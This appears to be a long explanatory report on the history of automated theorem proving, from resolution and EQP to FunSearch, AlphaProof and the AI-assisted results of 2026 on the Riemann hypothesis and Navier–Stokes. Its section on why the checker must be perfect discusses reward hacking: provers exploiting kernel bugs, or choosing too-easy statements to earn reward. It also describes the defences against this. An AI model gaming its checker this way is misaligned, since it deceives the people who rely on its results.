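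The principle can mislead. The number e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it begins 262,537,412,640,768,743.999999999999, followed by 25, so someone who stopped before the 25 might conclude that it is. Advanced number theory explains why it is so close to a whole number.

Experts' record on bigger questions is mixed too. Gowers reported that most mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis was probably true, and the proof of November 2026 showed they were right. Most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it turned out to be false. Still, a guide that is often wrong can be extremely valuable, as the example with 20 steps shows.

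### Methods that mathematicians pass on

Mathematicians can use known theorems instead of rediscovering everything alone. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, Gowers (2022) analyses how an experienced mathematician thinks of using a particular known theorem. His example concerns the difference between finding an object for each condition in an infinite list and finding one object that meets all of them.

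Suppose one wants to show that some number between 0 and 1 solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, apart from 0 = 0. (The number √½ won't do, because it solves 2x² − 1 = 0.) For any single equation this is trivial, because it has only finitely many solutions. The difficulty is to avoid all the equations at once. An experienced mathematician knows a general approach to such problems, which is to find a sense of "small" with two properties:

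- Infinitely many small sets, if one can arrange them in a list, still make up only a small set.
- The whole space is not small.

A set is small here if intervals of arbitrarily short total length can cover it. Any finite set is small, and one can list all the equations, so the numbers that solve some equation form a small set. The interval from 0 to 1 is not small, so it must contain numbers that solve none of the equations.

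Textbooks state theorems that use particular senses of "small", but looking for a suitable sense is a rule of thumb that people learn through experience. Gowers thinks that people who haven't learned it are usually bad at spotting when such theorems apply. He would like to store these rules in a program's library alongside the theorems, but he recognizes the risk of cheating by adding a new rule for every hard problem. His test is whether the explanation of a proof would satisfy an undergraduate who asked how anyone could have thought of it.

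A stored method helps only those who can pick it out from all the others. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2022), it was unclear in 2003 whether a program could choose the relevant facts from a library of about 80,000, or whether this was "a mysterious power of mathematicians". Reasonably good algorithms for choosing them started to appear soon afterwards.

Mathematicians pass on much more of their know-how by working together than in print. Gowers calls a proof "motivated" if its presentation makes clear where the ideas come from. According to the University of Cambridge abstract of his talk *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, much of the literature is full of definitions and lemmas that seem to come out of nowhere and prove useful only much later. Azerbayev argues that if the method of finding proofs were easy to put into words, textbooks would teach it directly by now,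 but students instead learn it by doing many exercises.

Of these explanations, stored methods and good definitions seem to me the most important, because they shorten proofs and leave later mathematicians fewer options at each step. Judgements of plausibility then help people choose among the remaining options. The choice of questions mainly affects how successful the published record looks.

### A program that imitated people

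Ganesalingam and Gowers tried to turn such observations into a program. Newell and Simon had also studied their own behaviour when they wrote their Logic Theory Machine of 1956, but most of the field switched to search methods in the 1960s because they were much more effective. Ganesalingam is a computer scientist with a background in mathematics and linguistics. He and Gowers discussed their design for three years, then wrote the program in ten days and the part that puts its proofs into English in another ten.

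The program solves elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, which are sets with a notion of distance. It keeps a list of hypotheses, a list of targets to prove, and an ordered list of moves, such as replacing a target by its definition or drawing a conclusion from a hypothesis. At each step it makes the first move that applies, and it never undoes a move. The two researchers could ban backtracking because they restricted themselves to what they called routine problems, which a good mathematician would solve easily without it.

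One of its proofs concerns a function f that never sends two different things to the same place. The program has to show that anything in both f(A) and f(B) is also in f(A ∩ B), where A ∩ B is the set of things in both A and B.

1. Let x be in both f(A) and f(B). Then there is a y in A with f(y) = x, and a z in B with f(z) = x.
2. Since f(y) = f(z), y and z are the same.
3. The target is now to find some u in both A and B with f(u) = x.
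4. Setting u = y finishes the proof.

In step 3, a blind search could try any object for u. The program instead writes down the conditions u must satisfy and looks for an object already in the problem that meets them.

In 2013 Gowers tested the program's proofs on his blog. He posted proofs of five results, each in three versions, and asked readers how well written and understandable they were. The Aperiodical's *Results of Gowers' mathematical writing experiment* explains that he had not told readers that the program wrote one version of each. An undergraduate and a graduate student had written the other two without knowing what their proofs were for. Gowers then revealed the program's role and asked readers to pick out its versions.

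Between 43% and 61% of voters correctly identified the program's proof, depending on the problem. Random guessing would have given 33%. On the first problem, which drew 1,260 votes, 628 people picked the program's proof, 131 had no idea, and 501 picked a person's proof, including 206 who said they were certain. Many of the votes came after the site Hacker News linked to the poll. The share who were right on the first problem was 56% before the link and 50% in the end.

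Readers did only slightly better than chance, even though the program's writing was repetitive, with every proof ending "we are done". But the test compared finished texts on easy problems, so it is weak evidence about whether the program reasoned as people do on hard ones, where they make false starts. Better evidence that the program imitated human reasoning is that each sentence of its write-up corresponds to a step it took, in the same order.

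The program was severely limited. Existing provers could already solve every problem it could solve. It couldn't rewrite algebraic expressions or solve problems that require constructing a sequence. It could not work out how to use the triangle inequality (the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour) until its designers stored it in a more convenient form. It also tended to fail on new problems for small technical reasons, though it made a few sensible moves before stopping.

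Its designers knew that search had been more successful. In 1996 a prover called EQP had solved the Robbins problem, open for six decades, in eight days of computing. The designers suggested that some proofs are successions of fairly arbitrary steps, with no sign that one is getting closer, and only a huge search will find them. Most proofs that mathematicians find have a story, in which someone identifies the main difficulty and gets round it. The distinction is helpful, but it would favour human methods only if no machine could learn to recognise the signs of progress that people use.

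### What became of the human-oriented approach

Gowers's 2022 project, funded by the Astera Institute, took the same approach with a larger team. He called it "good old-fashioned" AI, which means working out how people do a task and then programming a computer to do it the same way. He discouraged any search that a human mathematician wouldn't also need, and he hoped to have programs within a few years that would be useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), he had already said he expected computers to overtake people at finding proofs within a few decades.

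Azerbayev responded to the manifesto on the day it appeared. He admired its questions but gave the program an "exceedingly low probability of success". He argued that researchers who write rules by hand keep discovering cases the rules don't cover, and that each new rule brings more of them. In vision, language and Go, people had succeeded by letting a machine learn methods too complicated for anyone to write down. He expected the human way of finding proofs to be at least as complicated as the human way of playing Go.

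By September 2025 the project had changed direction. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers proposed a collection of proofs that would show how somebody could have thought of each idea, partly to train AI. He thought language models had learned to "guess and check", testing one intelligent guess after another until one happened to work, because published papers leave out the failed guesses and the reasons they failed. The $9 million AI for Math Fund chose this as one of its 29 projects, and Gowers aimed for about 1,000 proofs in two years.

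Contributors were to enter proofs by selecting text, clicking buttons, choosing from short menus and accepting obvious suggestions. The interface didn't let them type, so that nobody could bring in a clever idea without showing its source. Deciding what a mathematician would find obvious was difficult. Although the project had set out to avoid machine learning, Gowers's rule of thumb was that a theorem is an obvious thing to use if it is among the first that ChatGPT suggests. When he asked it how to show that some function takes the value 1, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, which was the right tool.

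The interface was due by the end of 2025. In a talk on 31 March 2026, Gowers (2026) demonstrated a working prototype, which he described as very preliminary. Anand Tadipatri, a member of his group, built most of it.

In the 2025 post Gowers also predicted that language models would plateau and struggle with research-level problems if researchers kept to current approaches. This prediction proved wrong within a year. In May 2026 he wrote that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had led him to raise his estimate of language models' abilities considerably. He later called OpenAI's solutions to ten problems extraordinarily impressive, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

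Azerbayev's view of how to build a prover has held up much better than Gowers's. But language models learned mathematics from what people wrote, so their success shows that nobody had to spell out human methods, not that those methods are dispensable. The programs may also have learned more of the reasons behind failed guesses than Gowers expected, either from the texts or from practising on problems with checkable answers.

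Gowers continued to defend the study of human methods, though "more tentatively", according to the abstract for the Isaac Newton Institute's *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?* His original question is still a good one, because building a machine that finds proofs doesn't explain why they could be found. Azerbayev foresaw this situation in 2022 and thought it would be unsatisfying, like having GPT-3, an early language model, without a theory of meaning.

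## How computer provers choose what to try

Every program that searches for proofs needs a way to choose its next step. The first programs to settle open problems used fixed rules that ignored the subject. Since then, researchers have increasingly used language models to make these choices.

### Resolution and the Robbins problem

Resolution proves a statement by deriving a contradiction from its opposite. The version that J. A. Robinson published in 1965 also handles statements about every x. Dean and Naibo quote his description of it as "machine-oriented, rather than human-oriented".

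Suppose a program has to prove that 4 is even, knowing that 0 is even and that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. With 4 written as (0 + 2) + 2, it starts from three lines, the last of which is the opposite of the target:

1. 0 is even.
2. x is not even, or x + 2 is even.
3. (0 + 2) + 2 is not even.

It then derives:

4. 0 + 2 is not even. (From 2 and 3, with 0 + 2 for x.)
5. 0 is not even. (From 2 and 4, with 0 for x.)
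6. A contradiction, from 1 and 5.

In the five-line proof of p → p at the start of this report, no rule indicated the right substitution. Here the program compares "x + 2" with "(0 + 2) + 2" and finds that they match when x is 0 + 2. Logicians call this unification. With it, the program doesn't have to guess among infinitely many values.

A program that uses unification still has to choose which two lines to combine. Lines 1 and 2 give "0 + 2 is even", which with line 2 gives "(0 + 2) + 2 is even", and so on for ever. Line 2 can also combine with a copy of itself. A program that has stored 50,000 lines has more than a billion pairs to choose from, so it needs a rule for the order. A common rule is to take short lines first, with an occasional old line so that every line eventually gets used.

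William McCune's program EQP, which solved the Robbins problem in 1996, had little more guidance than that. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had proposed three equations about "or" and "not":

- x or y = y or x
- x or (y or z) = (x or y) or z
- not (not (x or y) or not (x or not y)) = x

All three hold in ordinary logic. Robbins asked whether every system that obeys them also obeys all the other laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not".

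Steve Winker made the problem small enough for the program by proving that the answer is yes if the three equations guarantee two elements X and Y for which "X or Y" equals X. Such elements are easy to find in ordinary logic, where "x or x" means the same as x, but nobody had derived an example from Robbins's equations.

EQP works by replacing part of one equation with the help of another, using unification to find where they match. It also treats some equations as one-way rules for simplifying expressions, which stops it from storing the same fact in many forms. McCune could set how long the expressions were allowed to get and how the program balanced old equations against new ones. Several weeks of runs with other settings failed. The successful run made 2,612,977 attempts at rewriting, which produced 49,548 equations, and ended with this pair:

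- X = x or x
- Y = not (not (x or x or x) or x)

In ordinary logic Y is always false, so adding it to X changes nothing. The derivation from Robbins's equations takes 13 lines, so EQP produced nearly 4,000 equations for every line of the derivation.

### Satisfiability solvers and Pythagorean triples

Some questions about numbers can be rewritten as SAT puzzles. One is the earlier question about colouring the numbers from 1 to n red or blue, which mathematicians call the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The puzzle has one letter for each number, and the letter is true if the number is red. Each triple with a² + b² = c² gives two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5, they are "at least one of 3, 4 and 5 is red" and "at least one of 3, 4 and 5 is not red". The puzzle for n has a solution exactly when some colouring leaves no triple all one colour.

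After some simplification, the puzzle for n = 7,825 has 3,745 letters, which allow about 10^1,127 combinations. A satisfiability solver narrows these down by following the consequences of its choices. Suppose it makes 5, 9 and 12 red. Then 13 has to be blue because 5² + 12² = 13², and 15 has to be blue because 9² + 12² = 15². If the solver then makes 8 blue, 17 has to be red because 8² + 15² = 17², so four choices have settled seven numbers. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver goes back and changes a choice. Modern solvers also work out which choices caused the contradiction, then use resolution to derive a new condition from the old ones that excludes that combination.

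Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a method called Cube and Conquer. It first divides the puzzle into a very large number of cases by fixing the colours of a few numbers, usually ones whose colours force the colours of many others. An ordinary solver then works on each case. The cases don't depend on one another, so they can run at once on many processors.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found a way to colour the numbers up to 7,824 with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, and proved that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The work took over four years of processor time, or about two days on their 800 cores. The proof fills about 200 terabytes, some 34,000 times as much as the file containing all of Lean's library Mathlib. A separate program checked the proof, so its length is no reason to doubt the result.

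A solver like this chooses letters by how they appear in the conditions, such as how often they occur, and has no information that they stand for numbers. Its guidance is better than EQP's because it adapts to each puzzle, but it still uses no mathematics beyond logic.

### FunSearch

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to suggest what to try. One of its problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, each point is a row of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 6,561 points. Three points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different.

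A simple program can build a cap set by taking the points in some order and keeping each one that doesn't complete a line with two it has already kept. In dictionary order, starting from 00000000, it keeps exactly the 2^8 = 256 points that contain no 2. Other orders give bigger sets. The largest set known before FunSearch had 496 points.

FunSearch looks for a good order. It does so by looking for a short piece of computer code that gives each point a priority, so that the simple program can take the points with the highest priority first. It repeats these steps:

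1. It takes two of the best pieces of code found so far and shows them, with their scores, to a language model called Codey, which Google had trained on computer code.
2. Codey writes a new piece of code in the same style.
3. The simple program uses the new code to build a cap set, and the size of that set is the score.
4. If the score is high enough, the code joins the store, and the weaker pieces gradually drop out.

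Because the simple program never completes a line, any code that runs gives a valid cap set, though possibly a small one. After about 2.5 million rounds, FunSearch had found a set of 512 points. A related search raised the known lower limit on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions.

FunSearch made 2.5 million attempts, and its creators tested whether the language model mattered by replacing it with random changes to the code. The search no longer found the same record-breaking objects. A satisfiability solver and a different language model also failed to find them. The creators suggested that FunSearch succeeds because it favours short programs. Dean and Naibo were not persuaded, and pointed out that trying every possible set also takes only a very short program. A more likely explanation is that a model trained on human-written code mostly suggests changes a programmer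 might try, while most random changes break the program.

### AlphaProof

The search improved the store of code but not Codey itself. AlphaProof, by contrast, updates its own model whenever it finds a proof. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, and *Nature* published the full method in November 2025.

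The system first needed problems to practise on. People have written far too few formal statements, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Each problem can be translated in many ways, and the result was 80 million statements, according to *Nature*'s press release. Some translations must be wrong, but they are still useful for practice because each is a definite statement that one can prove or refute.

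AlphaProof then treats each statement as a game. A position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a Lean tactic. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is, and a search explores the most promising sequences of moves further, as in AlphaZero, the company's earlier program for chess and Go. Unlike in chess, some moves split the position into parts that must all be proved. Induction, for example, leaves two things to prove, the case of 0 and the step from n to n + 1. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on a post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, AlphaProof therefore rates such a position by its hardest part.

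Whenever Lean accepts a proof or a refutation, training makes the network more likely to choose the moves in it. The improved network can then solve harder problems, and it trains on those solutions too.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a further stage for the hardest problems, in which the system generates millions of variants of a problem and trains on them until it can solve the original. Course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai compare this to the way people solve a simpler version of a problem first. The comparison is fair, though a person would try only a handful of versions.

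Of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

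People translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Student contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Several problems also asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. For example, one asked for all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property, and the only such pair was (1, 1). A prover needs a definite statement to start from, so a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated hundreds of candidate answers with the help of short computer programs, according to a passage of the paper quoted in the discussion thread Wieser opened (*AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, 2025). AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can eliminate wrong candidates and confirm the right one.

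### Why the checker has to be perfect

AlphaProof learns from its own successes, so it needs a reliable way to recognise them. Suppose a prover finds a correct proof of a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and its checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect proofs. In a million attempts, the checker accepts 100 correct proofs and about 10,000 incorrect ones. About 99% of the proofs the prover learns from are then wrong, and training mainly makes it better at producing incorrect proofs that the checker accepts. Harder problems make this worse, because correct proofs become rarer while the checker's error rate stays the same.

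If the checker never accepts a wrong proof, only the 100 correct proofs pass, and the prover's many failures just waste time. The checker also needs no human graders, so only computing power limits how much the prover can practice.

Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, consider a less demanding alternative: training a second model to predict whether a proof attempt is any good. Such a model could give partial credit, whereas a proof assistant usually accepts or rejects an attempt only at the end, so a prover that is still failing at everything has little to learn from. They accept that the second model would have no logical authority, but it could sensibly suggest where to look while the proof assistant still decided what counts as a proof.

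Lean's kernel has had bugs too, as described earlier. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, though he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. He still thought the real remedy was a checker that had itself been formally proved correct, and he wrote one, called con-leche.

Even with a flawless kernel, a system that writes both the statement and the proof could earn its reward by choosing a statement that is too easy. The usual defence is to give the prover a statement it cannot change. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November as 17 million lines of Lean, far too many to read, volunteers put Mathlib's version of the statement in a separate file. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent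 tools then confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement.

### General models that reason in ordinary language

AlphaProof's approach did not lead for long. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad with general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. Alexander Wei of OpenAI told Scientific American that his team wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics.

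Google DeepMind had described the trade-off the year before. Models that work in ordinary language can learn from far more text than exists in any formal language, but they can produce steps that look plausible and are wrong. OpenAI had this problem in February 2026, when it published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI (2026) at first believed that its solution to the second problem was probably correct, but withdrew that judgement after experts examined the solution.

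Asperti and colleagues describe how companies typically train such models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. In the second, it learns from worked examples, such as Lean statements together with their proofs. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. People, automatic tests or a proof assistant can determine which attempts succeed.

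A trained model can also use more computing power on a single problem by making many attempts and keeping the best, criticising and revising its own work, or using tools such as calculators and provers. The systems of 2026 do all of this for days at a time, often with many copies of the model working together.

Anthropic reports that in August 2026 a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were copies of itself. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function and reviewed one another's arguments. The staff member contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going".

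The effort did not settle the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the 41.6% proved before. Other subagents then looked for counterexamples, checked 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes three and a half hours of this work by one subagent. The coordinating copy of Claude had told the subagent to develop a particular idea. The subagent found that the idea did not work, but got a result by using the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. A program like EQP can't do this, because it can't recognise that a failed approach contains something useful.

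OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem relied more on the number of agents and on researchers' decisions about what they should work on. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), researchers divided the agents into groups and asked some to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they need not. They also assigned easier problems. When nearly 100 agents settled a similar question for fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also periodically used a model to summarize each group's most useful insights and passed the summaries to the other groups. The group that succeeded had received one of these summaries.

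Mathematicians commonly work on an easier version of a problem first, and here people chose the easier version. A person also guided the search for the Riemann hypothesis proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof, describes guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

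### Turning an argument into Lean

An argument in ordinary language still needs checking, and the same models now do most of the translation into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that a model found the arguments, people used it to write them up as papers, and it then formalized each one. For Navier–Stokes, formalization took another 17 hours after the 88-hour search.

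This order makes the search for a formal proof much easier because the written argument supplies the lemmas and the model can work on each one separately. Working on lemmas separately produced most of the saving in the 20-step worked example.

The largest documented case is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved. Anthropic used Claude to formalize it in August 2026, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively.

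The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. Prove2Me maps all the project's statements and their dependencies, and the agents use the map to decide what to prove next. It stores statements separately from proofs, so one agent can rely on a lemma while another is still proving it. It also describes each statement in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse earlier work.

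The job took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib, with about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People sometimes suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's technical report, the only Lean written by people was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote all the other statements and checked one another's. A mistake in an intermediate statement could waste a lot of work, but it couldn't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks the whole chain down to the axioms.

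Formalization can also help with the search for a proof. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses while it is still looking for an argument, much as it uses numerical experiments.

### What the laboratories have not disclosed

Far less is public about these systems than about the older ones. Anyone can read how resolution works, and AlphaProof's training method is in *Nature*. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement describes its model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and gives the date its training began, but it doesn't explain how the company trained the model or how much of that training used Lean to judge the model's output. Knowing this would show whether a perfect checker was essential to the progress of 2026 or only confirmed the results afterwards.

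The companies have published more about the searches themselves, but these accounts are incomplete. OpenAI released a narration of the model's thinking for each of its ten results, though such narrations may omit much. Anthropic's transcript of the subagent leaves out the text of its reasoning. Anthropic's longer account, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, is Claude's own retelling from the logs, and according to a note at the front, nobody has independently verified its mathematics.

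Failures are even harder to find. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. OpenAI disclosed more about the 722 papers it released in October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI says that its model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and it sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven.

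### Whether learned guidance is still brute force

Dean and Naibo classed EQP, FunSearch and the solver for Pythagorean triples as brute force, and their reasons apply quite well to the newer systems. AlphaProof generates and tests more candidates than any person could follow. Its learning method is general, since a version of it also plays chess. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, and if there had been nothing to find, they could have continued until somebody stopped them.

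EQP tried expressions in an order set mainly by their length and age, and would have done the same for any other equations. A language model's suggestions, by contrast, depend on the problem. The FunSearch experiment is the clearest evidence that this difference matters, because the search failed when random changes replaced the model, even though the scoring stayed the same. Timothy Gowers, who helped to grade AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, was impressed that the program could come up with a non-obvious construction in one of them, and thought this was well beyond the state of the art.

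Alberto Naibo, one of the two philosophers, has given both answers. A year after his paper with Dean, he co-authored *Thinking Machines*, which says it is hard to deny that language models show "some form of genuinely creative behavior". The article uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. It also notes her reservation that AI matches human creativity only in small areas of science and art.

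The two answers are compatible. Boden's definition applies to the result of a search, so even an enormous brute-force search can produce a surprising idea. It is more useful to compare systems by how many attempts they need and how much each attempt contains. EQP needed 2.6 million attempts, each a single rewriting step. FunSearch needed about as many, but each was a complete piece of code. Claude tried 650 ideas in its first session on the Riemann hypothesis, each an approach to the problem, and it had a new theorem less than two days into its second session.

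By this measure the newer systems are much more selective, and "brute force" is a poor description of them. The size of the difference is uncertain because the 650 ideas are only those Claude tried. It may have considered and dropped many others in reasoning that Anthropic has not published.

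## Open problems that computers have settled

Most of the open questions that language models settled in early 2026 were ones few people had worked on. Many came from the long list of problems left by Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American, these suited the models because there are so many of them, and because a model can easily find an existing proof that even experts have missed. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) recalls that people could at first laugh off the "solutions", since many of the answers were already in the literature. He raised his estimate of the models' ability in May because the model produced what he considered a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him.

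Better-known problems soon followed. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the first somewhat famous one was Erdős's unit distance conjecture, whose disproof OpenAI announced on 20 May. The conjecture concerns placing n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than n, but the disproof gives arrangements with more pairs than that would allow.

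In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers picks out two of them. One solution is a group (a collection of operations that one can combine and undo) that is not "sofic", which roughly means that shuffles of finite sets can't imitate it well. Nobody had known whether such a group existed. The other problem is about joining every two of n points with a line in one of k colours. With two colours, six points always force a single-coloured triangle, and with three colours, 17 points do. The model proved that the number of points needed to force such a triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

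### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how pressure, viscosity and outside forces accelerate each small piece of a fluid. The official prize problem can be solved by finding a flow that develops a singularity under an outside force, provided the force stays smooth. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because one could write down any flow whose speed becomes infinite and calculate the force that would produce it, letting the force become infinite too.

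Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed a promising approach to problems of this kind. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains that they build a flow in rounds. Each round adds a small ripple, much finer than the existing flow, which amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. The next round then adds a still finer one. If, for example, each round doubled the top speed and took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into twice the length of the first, and the speed would grow without limit in that time. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this for some fluid equations with a force that was fairly, but not perfectly, smooth.

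Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University closed that gap for several equations. Tao (2026) reported on 7 September, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, that these include the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. AI contributed significantly to the arguments, which the two had spent weeks rewriting into an acceptable form. They checked the results in Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they held back a fourth result, for the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened viscosity, because Lean had not finished checking it. Hours after Buckmaster posted about their progress, OpenAI announced its solution for the full Navier–Stokes equations.

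The timing led to a bitter dispute. Buckmaster published a statement about his dealings with OpenAI, and Williams reports allegations that the company bullied Buckmaster and Alpöge. Tao wrote that outside events had forced the pair to release their work far earlier than planned. Commenters on the Computational Complexity post claimed that OpenAI chose the problem because it had heard that people were close to solving it. They gave no evidence of OpenAI's motives, but people were making progress. Tao (2026) wrote five days before the announcement that the problem had until recently been on track to be one of the most promising examples of people and AI succeeding together.

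OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on a problem that experts already thought was within reach, so the result is weaker evidence about problems that nobody has a plan to solve.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a proof of it, but that check does not establish that the written argument is correct.

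On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster went further than OpenAI and proved that a singularity can form with no outside force in the Navier–Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, in the Euler equations. They used AI heavily for both proofs and checked both in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that keeps repeating its own pattern at ever smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

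A much simpler example shows how an approximate answer can lead to an exact one. The square of 1.414 is 1.999396, slightly less than 2, and the square of 1.415 is 2.002225, slightly more. Since squares change continuously, some number between 1.414 and 1.415 has a square of exactly 2. One can prove that this number exists without writing it out in full. For a fluid, the approximate solution is an entire flow instead of a number, and controlling the error is far harder.

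### The October release

OpenAI used far less effort per problem for the 722 manuscripts it released on 6 October, mostly giving its model a single prompt for each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through OpenAI's account of the results. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems, out of the roughly 4,000 the model attempted. A problem can appear in more than one row.

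| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of any kind | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |
| Counterexample | 78 | 2.0% |

One model made progress on 9.3% of the problems on a list that the model's maker chose. This took little effort. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The figure doesn't show how much more effort would help. If the model had a 9.3% chance of solving each problem every time it tried, ten independent attempts per problem would settle about 62% of them. If it could always solve 9.3% of the problems and never the rest, further attempts would add nothing. The truth is probably in between, but finding out where would take more than one attempt per problem.

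The figure also isn't the share of all open questions the model could settle. People have already tried and failed to solve the well-known problems, so obscure ones might be easier, but OpenAI may have left out problems it thought were hopeless. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, but the two rates are hard to compare without knowing how OpenAI chose each list.

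Errors were fairly rare among the results that OpenAI released. Besides the three papers it withdrew over a sign error, 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. But Lean hasn't checked the main theorem of every paper that comes with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 theorems out of 290 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished.

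Many of the results were on questions that specialists cared about. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) lists five papers on percolation, the study of whether a path can run through a random network. He worked hard on these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s without solving them.

The release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The weaker version is that their real parts all stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. If that number were 0.9, the usual estimate of the number of primes up to 10^20 would be off by at most about 10^18, ignoring smaller factors. The full hypothesis would reduce this to about 10^10. Experts had worked through the proof by 19 October. One mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta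 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Some results had no practical use. One paper gave a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n × log n operations for n data points, and the new one takes n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, the new method would save about a hundredth of one operation out of about 30 billion, even if its constant factor were as good as the usual method's.

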